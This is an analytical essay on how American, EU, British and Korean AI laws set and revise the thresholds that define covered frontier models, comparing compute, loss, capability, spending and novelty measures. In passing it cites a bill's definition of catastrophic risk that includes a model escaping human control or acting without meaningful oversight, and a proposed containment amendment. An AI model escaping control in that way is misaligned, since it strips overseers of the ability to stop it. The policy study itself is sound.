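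An earlier projection by Epoch AI was fairly accurate. It calculated that the top models would pass 10^26 in 2024 if compute kept growing fourfold a year. xAI's Grok-3 was the first model known to do so, in February 2025, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26. The forecast for 2027 is harder to check without developers' figures, but Anthropic's disclosure suggests that 30 may be too high. If a leading company trained most of its 2026 models below the threshold, outsiders have probably been overestimating how many models exceed it.

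Supporters of a lower threshold have to answer the complaint that it would cover too much. In October 2026 David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump White House on AI, objected to a draft federal bill that would treat models above 10^25 as frontier models. He said Anthropic had written the bill. Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

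The model counts support part of this. The 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025 already included one from the Saudi oil company Aramco, and the number can only have grown since. But a legislature can protect startups without raising the compute threshold, as SB 53 does by applying its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue.

Sacks and Anthropic may also disagree about what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger has to fall over time, while one meant to cover only the few most advanced models has to rise. Starting from 10^26 in 2024, a threshold that followed a threefold fall in compute needs each year would have reached 1.1 × 10^25 by 2026. One that followed 4.6-fold growth a year in the largest runs would have reached 2.1 × 10^27, almost 200 times higher. If a regulator has the power to move the threshold, the statute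 needs to specify which of these purposes it should serve.

### When the measure itself fails

The United States had a similar experience with supercomputers. In the 1990s and early 2000s, its export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second (MTOPS). MTOPS measures a machine's speed, whereas the FLOP count in an AI law measures the total computation used to train a model.

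Commercial computers improved so quickly that the original definition was soon obsolete. The Clinton administration revised the limit repeatedly, because an outdated one would have hurt American computer makers competing abroad. The power to change the number worked until MTOPS itself became obsolete as a measure. For several years after that, the controls were "ineffective at best", according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*.

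An AI regulator that can change only the compute threshold could end up in the same position. Lowering the threshold to 10^23 operations to include a dangerous distilled model would have covered at least 324 models even in early 2025. The regulator still couldn't respond to a model that becomes dangerous only when a user uses a lot of compute on each answer.

### What else a law could measure

Every alternative to compute leaves the regulator with something to judge.

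| Measure | When a developer knows the result | How it goes out of date | What the regulator must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, roughly | Models need less of it | Which operations count |
| Spending | Before training, roughly | Prices fall and budgets grow | Which costs count |
| Pretraining loss | After pretraining | Later training adds capability it misses | Which text to test on, and what a score means |
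| Capability | After training | Models outgrow the tests | Which tests to use, and what counts as passing |
| Risk | After training, and only roughly | Safeguards and threats change | Which harms matter, and how likely they are |
| Novelty | When the regulator decides | Models drop out as they become familiar | When it understands a model well enough |

Pretraining loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text, is the newest candidate for defining frontier AI. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories use it to set common limits on their own progress. He argued that loss reflects broad ability in a single number and that developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Both reasons would also apply to a legal definition.

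Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), arguing that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. In the figures that 机器之心 reproduces, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general capability. OpenAI's o3, which relies on much more reinforcement learning, had a worse loss of 0.902 but scored 149. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would therefore have covered GPT-4.5 but missed o3, the more capable model.

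Loss is also easy to manipulate, because customers don't buy a model for its loss. A developer could make its loss look worse with a small change near the end of pretraining, without making the finished product any worse. To look worse on a capability test, it would have to sell a weaker model or lie. A regulator also can't compare the losses that companies now publish. GPT-4o has a loss of 0.904 on OpenAI's scale and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 0.279 on Anthropic's, although the two score almost the same on the capability index.

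Testing capability directly removes one of the two proxies, so efficiency gains no longer matter. But testing involves many choices. Anthropic's index, for example, uses the best internal settings for Claude and only the public settings for OpenAI's models, which makes the comparison uneven. An agency that wanted a model to pass or fail could often get that result by choosing how much effort to put into drawing out the model's best performance.

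A law can try to avoid testing models by expressing capability as an amount of training compute, as the May 2024 version of SB 1047 did by using a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations as its yardstick. On Epoch AI's 80% range, the equivalent amount in 2026 could be between 4 × 10^22 and 2.5 × 10^25 operations. An agency that had to announce a single figure could defend almost any number in that range, which spans a factor of more than 600, so it would have much more discretion than the technical wording suggests.

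The law is meant to address risk, and a definition based on risk could exempt a capable model that is demonstrably safe. But risk is also the hardest criterion to measure. Biden's order partly solved this by naming kinds of harm, such as helping non-experts make chemical weapons, without specifying how well a model had to perform. A statute written this way would let the agency set the performance threshold but not extend its scope to areas such as copyright or misinformation.

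An auditor can check a company's spending, but a spending threshold still goes out of date. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At the 2026 rate, it would spend $1 billion in about nine days. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal for regulating companies uses $1 billion a year as an illustrative figure, though theirs covers research and development and Anthropic's also includes the cost of serving customers. As the industry grows, a fixed threshold will pull in companies well behind the leaders. Someone has to raise it, but that is a fairly simple decision.

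A definition based on novelty would cover models that regulators do not yet understand. American chemical law works this way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the country, and anything missing from the list counts as new. A novelty definition would keep the scope of AI regulation from growing forever, because models would leave it as they became familiar. But familiarity is a matter of judgment, unlike a chemical's presence on a list, so an agency could go on finding a model unfamiliar for as long as it liked. Novelty therefore gives the regulator more control over its own scope than any of the other measures, unless the statute sets a deadline after which a model drops out.

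A law can combine a compute threshold with other measures. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that compute may be most useful as a first filter, to find the models that need a closer look. A legislature could then set the threshold low, since crossing it would only require a developer to report and test the model. Heavier duties would depend on the test results. Most of the regulator's discretion would lie in the testing, so a statute that tightly controlled the compute threshold but not the tests would hardly limit the regulator's scope.

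## What scope powers do American AI laws and bills contain?

The widest scope powers in American AI policy are in texts with no legal force. The revoked Executive Order 14110 left nearly every technical choice to the Commerce Department, and the Center for AI Policy's model bill never became law. California's SB 53, which is in force, only lets an agency make recommendations. The scope power in the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act falls between these extremes and allows changes in only one direction.

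The table runs roughly from least to most discretion.

| Text | Status | Who decides | What may change | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | California's legislature, on an agency's advice | The definitions | Either | Yearly advice |
| Senator Blackburn's bill | Proposed | Congress, on a White House office's advice | The section on frontier developers | Either | Yearly advice |
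| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | A state agency | Compute figures, but not the cost floor | Either | From January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Since revised | An under secretary of commerce | Compute, revenue and spending thresholds | Up only | Review at least every two years |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in 2025 | The Commerce Department | All the technical conditions | Either | Regularly, as needed |
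| Center for AI Policy's model bill | Never enacted | The head of a new agency | All the technical thresholds | Either | Yearly review of the high-concern thresholds |

### Thresholds that stay in the statute

If California's Department of Technology concludes in 2027 that the 10^26 threshold misses dangerous models, it will have to persuade the legislature to pass a bill that the governor will sign. An earlier draft would have avoided this by giving the attorney general rulemaking power. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained in July 2025 that this power would keep the law "responsive to technological advancements". The attorney general would also have run the system for reporting safety incidents, so one office would have both decided which companies counted as large and received companies' reports.

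Removing the power did not immediately win over the bill's opponents. In September the committee still listed two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as opposed. Three more, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. The committee noted that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest text. Anthropic supported the bill.

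New York's legislature has already changed the scope of the RAISE Act, dropping distilled models in March 2026. So a legislature can sometimes act quickly, although this change made the law narrower.

Illinois has since joined the other two states with SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, counts it among three enacted state laws that rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The states' main definitions are similar enough that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a June 2026 federal draft as largely matching all of them. That similarity may not last, because if California's legislature lowers its threshold on the department's advice, the other two states' thresholds would not change with it.

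A federal bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn takes California's approach. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would assess the section on frontier developers every year and recommend updates, according to the Office of Sen. Blackburn. Another part of the bill would have the Federal Trade Commission write rules on minimum safeguards, but Congress would keep control of the frontier section's scope. The bill would also override state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so states could not compensate if Congress ignored the recommendations.

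### SB 1047's cost floor

SB 1047 would have let a state agency raise or lower the bill's compute threshold, but not its $100 million cost floor. In arguing that the bill would not burden startups, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee pointed out that the floor could not be changed "except by future legislative action".

The floor would have made it much harder for the agency to widen the law's scope. Suppose a company spent $20 million on a dangerous model that took 2 × 10^25 operations. The agency could have lowered the threshold to 10^25, but the law still wouldn't have covered the model, because it cost too little.

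Falling computing prices would have made this worse. If prices halved after the law took effect, a training run that had cost $120 million would cost $60 million and drop out of the law's scope, and the agency could not bring it back. The agency could formally raise or lower the threshold, but over time its changes would have affected only expensive models.

### How the FRONTIER Act would change its thresholds

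Section 3(f) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the scope power to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in the higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Training compute | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
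|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new frontier model and report safety incidents |
| Large | Same | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, pass a yearly audit, and register |
| Very large | Same | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed independent body |

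The Under Secretary could raise, but not lower, any number in the table's compute, revenue and spending columns by rule, after notice and comment. Each threshold would have to be set at the level "best calculated" to cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and to leave out the rest. In setting it, the Under Secretary would have to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware, the cost of developing models, inflation, and the effect on companies.

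The Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years, decide "whether an increase is warranted", and publish the decision with its reasons. A change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication of the final rule, and would apply only to obligations arising after that.

Even a fast increase would take about a year, with six months for the rulemaking and six for the delay. If the Under Secretary started only at the end of a two-year review period, it would take three years. The largest training runs would grow almost 100-fold in those three years at the rate Epoch AI estimates, which is 4.6-fold a year.

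The 180-day delay is odd in a power that can only reduce what companies must do. Delays usually give companies time to prepare for new duties, but this one would keep existing duties in place for six months after the government had decided to lift them. The list of criteria would also make more sense if the power worked in both directions, since improvements in algorithms are mostly a reason to lower the compute threshold. The Under Secretary could treat them only as a reason not to raise it.

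Section 3(f) also does not specify whether an official could reverse an increase. Suppose one Under Secretary raises the compute threshold to 10^27, and the next concludes that this was a mistake. Moving it back to 10^26 would undo a rule, which agencies can normally do, but it would also lower the threshold, which the section does not authorize. A company brought back into scope would have a good reason to sue. An Under Secretary who knew this might hesitate to raise the threshold.

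### What a power only to raise can fix

A power to raise thresholds helps when a law starts to cover too much. Many of the models trained with more than 10^26 operations in the next few years will probably be ordinary, and the Under Secretary could exempt them by raising the threshold, without waiting for Congress. The revenue and spending thresholds also need to rise with inflation and the growth of the industry.

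The sponsors present the power's narrowness as an advantage. The Office of Rep. Trahan calls the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority "narrow", though its summary gives no reason for allowing only increases in the thresholds. A statement that the Office of Rep. Obernolte published with the bill argues that tying coverage to large investments in AI research lets smaller innovators avoid "unnecessary federal red tape". An increase-only power fits that aim, because a company below the thresholds would know that no official could lower them to cover it.

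But the power would be a clumsy way to help small companies. The lowest tier has no revenue or spending minimum, so the Under Secretary could release a startup from it only by raising the compute threshold for everyone. Suppose a startup trains a harmless model with 2 × 10^26 operations and the Under Secretary raises the threshold to 3 × 10^26. That would exempt the startup, but also a company that spends $20 billion on AI and has never trained a model above the new threshold. The larger company would leave all three tiers, because the "large" and "very large" tiers include only frontier developers.

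The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, had a revenue threshold for frontier developers, as FPF notes. The FRONTIER Act dropped it, which brought in well-funded laboratories that have little or nothing to sell. This also removed one way to exempt small companies without changing the compute threshold.

A regulator that can only raise thresholds cannot fix a law that covers too little. The bill, like the state laws, would leave out most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. If one of them turned out to be dangerous, the Under Secretary could not bring it into scope by lowering the threshold or by replacing training compute with a better measure, such as test results.

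The Under Secretary would have a little influence over which compute counts toward the threshold. The bill adds the compute from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other substantial modification" to the compute from the original training run, and the Under Secretary would write the criteria for a substantial modification. Broad criteria might push a few models over 10^26 operations, but they could not bring a model over that threshold if it took a tenth as many operations in total.

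### The case for reversing the direction

The Canary Institute, an AI policy group, wants the sponsors to reverse the Under Secretary's power over the compute threshold, so that the Under Secretary could lower it but not raise it. This makes sense if the law is meant to catch a fixed level of danger, because the threshold would then have to fall over time.

The optimal delegation model supports the same conclusion. In that model, giving the regulator power to narrow coverage but not widen it works well only if the law starts with wide coverage. A threshold of 10^26 is too high for that, because it misses most of a leading developer's new models. Congress could start at 10^25 and let the Under Secretary raise the threshold, or keep 10^26 and let the Under Secretary lower it.

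A power only to lower the threshold has the opposite weakness. As training runs grow, more harmless models would cross the threshold, and only Congress could take them out of scope. The power would also worry smaller developers, since any of them could come into scope later. The Under Secretary could protect them from the heavier duties by raising the revenue and spending thresholds, which the Canary Institute's proposal would not affect. But startups would still have the duties of the lowest tier unless Congress gave that tier a revenue minimum again.

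Changing the word "increase" to "decrease" would not be enough, because the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers only frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model could do this by helping someone build a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control. A smaller model therefore cannot present a catastrophic risk under the bill's definition, however dangerous it is.

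This definition causes no problem for an official deciding which covered models to release from coverage. But an official who wanted to lower the threshold would have to find a catastrophic risk in models that, by definition, cannot present one. Anyone rewriting the clause would need to define the risk without mentioning frontier models.

The evidence about efficiency favors the Canary Institute's argument about the direction of the compute threshold, but the sponsors have the better argument about money, because prices and budgets tend to rise.

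### Emergency orders

The July bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict an individual frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if the developer uses the model only internally (Section 8). The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request and carry the burden of proof. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

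Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order followed, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. A developer could then ask the federal trial court in Washington to set the final order aside as arbitrary or unlawful. The Secretary would have to send Congress a copy of every order within three days. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

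An order mostly could not cover dangerous models below the compute threshold, because it can name only a frontier model. The Secretary could not, for example, name a model trained with 10^25 operations. But an order would automatically cover modified versions of the model it names, including ones that a developer makes smaller, and any later model trained in substantial part on the named model's outputs, whatever its training compute.

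The second exception deals with distillation, one of the main weaknesses of compute thresholds. But an order binds only the named developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. An unrelated company that copied the model's abilities by training on its answers would probably be free to continue.

Section 8's exclusivity clause would also bar any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to the section. A developer could sue over any attempt to do so. This would make it harder for the Commerce Department to repeat its June 2026 use of export controls against Anthropic. The department could argue that it was acting for a different reason, but the clause would still apply if catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the reason.

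Raising the compute threshold would therefore prevent the Secretary from issuing emergency orders against models that fell below the new threshold, but it would also remove their developers' protection under the exclusivity clause. Officials who wanted to restrict those models could again look for authority in laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

### What would happen to state law

The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the bill targeted.

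This would have made each increase in the threshold more important. It is unclear whether a state could have regulated a model that left the federal law's scope. The clause applied to developers of any AI model, not just frontier models, but all three areas depended largely on catastrophic risk, which the bill defined as a risk from frontier models. If the clause still blocked state rules for a model outside the federal law's scope, that model would have had no transparency rules. Otherwise, states could have regulated it.

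Critics mostly attacked this part of the bill. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the override of state safeguards controversial and objected that whistleblowers would have no channel for reporting violations. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) had called the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower limits on state law and somewhat stronger federal powers.

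### Wide powers with light and heavy duties

Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to keep the technical conditions for reporting up to date, but it didn't list criteria for changes or restrict whether they could widen or narrow the scope. The conditions also covered large computing clusters, so the department could have changed which data centers had to report as well as which models. But the burden on companies in scope was light because they mainly had to give the government information.

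The Center for AI Policy's model bill combined a similarly wide power with much heavier duties, including permits for high-concern systems. A system could qualify as high-concern either by having a capability that might pose a major security risk or by being "at or very near the frontier of AI development", on the theory that nobody yet fully understood the threats from such systems. The second test would have moved as the technology advanced, without any new rule, but the agency would still have had to judge which systems were close enough to the frontier to qualify.

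Mowshowitz initially relied on Gemini, Google's AI model, to summarize the rulemaking sections. According to its summary, the head of the agency could update technical definitions and speed up certain rules, while Congress could review and disapprove rules. A change would then have taken effect unless Congress stopped it, whereas under Blackburn's bill any change would require Congress to act.

### The proposals of late 2026

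The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23, and the bill was still pending there in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). That month, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, pushed for the committee to consider amendments (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). He wanted to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

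Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Representative Jay Obernolte, who led the original with her, has not formally joined the new version, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). On December 4, Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted the new version as one of three serious frontier AI bills in Congress. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so a model no longer covered by federal rules could still be subject to state rules.

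Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government testers inside companies and let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require developers to keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. A scope decision under either bill could burden a company far more than one under SB 53.

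The comparison by Hashim and colleagues does not cover how any of the three bills would update its thresholds. When the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline on November 19, Jacobs described the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The announcement does not specify who would adapt it or what they could change. According to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft followed on December 2, which the sponsors can still rewrite before they introduce the bill.

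Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about fivefold if it fell threefold a year, and more than 30-fold if it fell tenfold a year. Any compute threshold that Congress wrote into the bill would therefore need an update before most of the law applied. Sponsors will also have to reintroduce any of these bills that the current Congress does not pass before it ends in early January 2027.

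Another proposal from November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would have agencies classify models by how dangerous they are. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defense, intelligence and health agencies would together set hazard levels and the safeguards for each. They would have six months to publish the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The framework compares these levels to the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and to laboratory biosafety levels. The agencies would have more control over scope than an official who could only adjust a number, because they would decide what makes a model dangerous.

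The draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in October drew complaints from two sides. David Sacks thought its 10^25 threshold would cover too many companies. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Who could change the threshold later would affect both complaints, though neither addressed it. An official who could raise the threshold could answer Sacks's objection, while one who could only lower it would make his objection stronger.

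## How do Europe, Britain and South Korea control changes of scope?

The European Union has enacted several of the scope powers that American lawmakers are still debating. Its AI Act lets the European Commission raise or lower a compute threshold, add other measures to it, cover or exempt a single model, and revise a list of high-risk uses. Britain and South Korea also let their governments set numbers that determine which services or models a law covers.

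### A threshold that is only a presumption

The AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", such as testing the model, reporting serious incidents and protecting it from cyberattacks. A model belongs to this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model above the 10^25 threshold is presumed to have such capabilities, but its developer can rebut the presumption.

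The EU's underlying test therefore changes without anyone amending it, because it follows the most advanced models rather than a fixed level of danger. The European Commission says in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that it does not take high-impact capabilities to mean a fixed level, and that it expects the level to change as models improve.

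The compute threshold still needs updating, and the law firm Pinsent Masons describes this as the Commission's statutory duty under Article 51(3). The article's reasons for a change include better algorithms, which mostly favour lowering the threshold, and more efficient hardware, which favours raising it. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators, so it would not have to rely on compute alone if that became a poor measure.

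Developers have to estimate their compute before the main training run. A developer that contests the presumption can offer evidence such as forecast test scores, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as evidence, because it treats them as a way of managing a systemic risk rather than proof that there is none. A developer that wins an exemption must notify the Commission again if the facts behind it change substantially.

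### Designating one model

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, compute, test results, autonomy and number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market.

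The Commission could use this power to designate some small, dangerous models that a compute threshold misses, but perhaps not all of them. It has to find that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. If a model gave expert help with biological weapons but was mediocre at everything else, its developer could reasonably argue that it does not qualify.

A developer's duties begin as soon as the Commission informs it of the designation. The developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and it must give new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months to ask again. It can also sue in the EU's General Court. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, cannot veto the designation of a single model, although they could block a change to the criteria in Annex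 XIII.

### The list of high-risk uses

A separate part of the Act regulates AI systems according to their use. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including hiring, education and law enforcement. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use if it falls within one of those areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. For example, the Commission could add a new kind of hiring tool, but it would probably have to leave companion chatbots to the legislature because they fit none of the eight areas.

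Removing a use is harder, because the Commission must find that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not reduce the overall level of protection. Article 6 exempts listed systems that do only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task. The Commission can add exemptions if it has concrete and reliable evidence that the systems pose no significant risk, but again it cannot lower the overall level of protection.

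The Commission can widen or narrow the list, but it has to meet a stricter test to narrow it. By contrast, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would let an official release models from its scope but not add them.

### What the EU treaty reserves for the legislature

The Commission makes most of these changes by delegated act, a measure that amends or supplements a law without the full legislative process. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows this only for "non-essential elements" of a law, and the legislature must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power it delegates.

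In a 2012 case about border surveillance at sea, the Court of Justice explained what makes an element essential. The Council had used a delegated power to adopt rules on when border guards could stop, board and search ships. The Court annulled the rules because they required political choices and seriously affected people's fundamental rights, and such choices had to be made in legislation even if the rules were useful.

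Deciding whom a law covers also looks like a political choice. The best defense of the Commission's power to change the 10^25 threshold is that Parliament and the Council made the main choice themselves when they decided to regulate the most advanced models, and the number only helps identify those models. On that reasoning, a modest change would probably be lawful, but a cut to 10^22 might not be, because the threshold would then cover thousands of models that nobody considers advanced.

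Article 97 of the Act also requires the Commission to consult experts from every member state before it adopts a delegated act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Delegation of Power and Committee Procedure* sets out. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. An objection from either stops the delegated act. It can take effect early if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

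The power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before it ends. Either can revoke it at any time, though delegated acts already in force would survive. They can veto a delegated act only as a whole, so if Parliament liked a new benchmark but disliked a new compute figure in the same act, it could not strike out the figure alone. The US Constitution bars Congress from giving itself a comparable veto.

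### Why the EU gives these powers to the Commission

An American legislature can create a specialist agency and give it broad rulemaking power. The EU has less freedom to do this because of *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment of the Court of Justice. The executive of the European Coal and Steel Community had let two private bodies run a system of levies on steelmakers that used scrap. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill and won. The Court held that the executive could delegate clearly defined tasks that it could supervise, but not wide discretion that amounted to making policy.

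The Court applied the idea more generously in 2014, when it ruled on Britain's challenge to the EU financial markets agency's power to ban short selling, a way of betting that a price will fall. The judges upheld the power because the law specified when the agency could act, required it to consult others, and made each ban lapse after three months unless the agency renewed it. They also stressed that courts could review the agency's decisions.

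*Meroni* does not restrict the AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, because the office is part of the Commission. It would restrict an independent agency if the EU moved the work to one. Such an agency could test models against fixed criteria and perhaps designate those that met them, but a broad power to decide what systemic risk means would be open to legal challenge. This gives the EU a reason to leave technical decisions to the Commission, which is a political body. The Commission also proposes legislation and negotiates trade agreements, so a decision about a threshold could become part of a wider negotiation.

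### Lawmakers change the scope themselves

When the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, no delegated act had changed the AI Act's compute threshold or added benchmarks to it. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used its powers to change the threshold or the high-risk list, or to have designated a model below 10^25 FLOP. The legislature has made the biggest changes in scope so far.

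The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made 43 numbered changes to the AI Act. One narrows the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI inside a product is high-risk. An AI feature that only shortens the wait for an elevator would not count as one, unless its failure could endanger someone. Another change moves machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's law on machines. Lawmakers also banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission could not have done this by delegated act, because it has no power to add to the list of banned practices.

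The Omnibus left the 10^25 presumption and the criteria for designating models unchanged, but it gave the Commission a new power, which it can use only to reduce duties. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where high-risk AI systems in certain products can skip requirements that other EU laws already cover, provided people remain at least as well protected.

According to the preamble, the AI Office also may not use a general power to avoid conditions that the Omnibus sets on a related enforcement power. The US Commerce Department faced no such rule when it used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

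The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it took effect about eight months later, in late July 2026. That is quick for a law affecting 27 countries, and not much slower than a delegated act that needs months of preparation and a six-month objection period. But Parliament and the Council had a strong reason to hurry, because the original high-risk rules were due to apply on August 2, before the necessary technical standards were ready.

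### Changing scope by guidance

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines took 87 days, less time than either. The Commission opened a public consultation on April 22, closed it a month later, showed a version to the member states on June 30, and published the final text on July 18. Neither Parliament nor the Council could veto the guidelines.

The guidelines set out which models count as general-purpose, a category with lighter duties than that of models with systemic risk. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", but developers would find it hard to check whether a model meets that description. The Commission started from the Act's preamble, which treats models with at least a billion parameters as general. It then estimated that training a model of that size on a large amount of data typically takes about 10^23 operations. Its earlier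 figure of 10^22 was based partly on smaller models that universities and nonprofits had trained purely for research, and the Commission decided these were unrepresentative.

A model must also be able to produce language, or to make images or video from text. Both this condition and the threshold of 10^23 training operations are only indicative. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 operations meets them but stays out of scope if it can do nothing else, while an unusually versatile model below 10^23 can come within scope. This flexibility makes the rule more accurate, but developers cannot be certain from training compute alone whether their models are in scope.

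The guidelines' one-third threshold for companies that modify someone else's model is not in the Act. If the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission treats crossing this threshold as one of only two events that oblige a developer to notify it. The other is crossing the 10^25 compute threshold. In the Commission's view, non-binding guidelines can therefore determine when a legal duty begins.

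### When the Commission uses the wrong instrument

A dispute over social media fees suggests how EU courts might react. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms pay an annual fee for their own supervision, based partly on their number of monthly users in the EU. The law required the Commission to set out the detailed method for calculating fees in a delegated act. The act it adopted in March 2023 listed possible sources of user numbers, including "any other information" available to the Commission, but gave no method for counting users. That method appeared in an annex to the decisions that billed each company.

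TikTok and Meta sued, and in September 2025 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, annulled their bills for 2023 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Services Act*, 2025). The court held in *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025) that the common counting method was an essential part of calculating the fee and had to be in a delegated act. The Commission had put it in an annex, which avoided both the consultation with national experts and the veto of Parliament and the Council. The judges did not object to having a common method or to the Commission's use of outside data.

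The Commission argued at the hearing that a detailed method in a delegated act would be "counter-productive", because it might need updating every year. AI regulators are likely to make the same argument about compute. The General Court rejected the Commission's argument, noting that the law's preamble gave technical change as a reason to use delegated acts. A regulator's need for speed did not entitle it to use a faster procedure than the one the legislature had chosen.

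The case was about money, but the ruling also affects scope. The Digital Services Act uses the same user count to decide which platforms are large enough for its strictest rules, and the judges held that the count must mean the same thing throughout the law. Whoever chooses the counting method therefore influences which companies those rules cover.

The AI guidelines have an annex on how to count training compute, and the method affects which models exceed 10^25. A developer just above the threshold could argue that this method, too, belongs in a delegated act. The Commission would have a better defense than it had against TikTok, because its guidelines are not binding and the AI Act permits but does not require a delegated act on measuring compute. The developer would probably have to wait for the Commission to enforce the rules against it and then challenge that decision. The one-third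 threshold for modified models looks more open to challenge, because the Act contains no such number.

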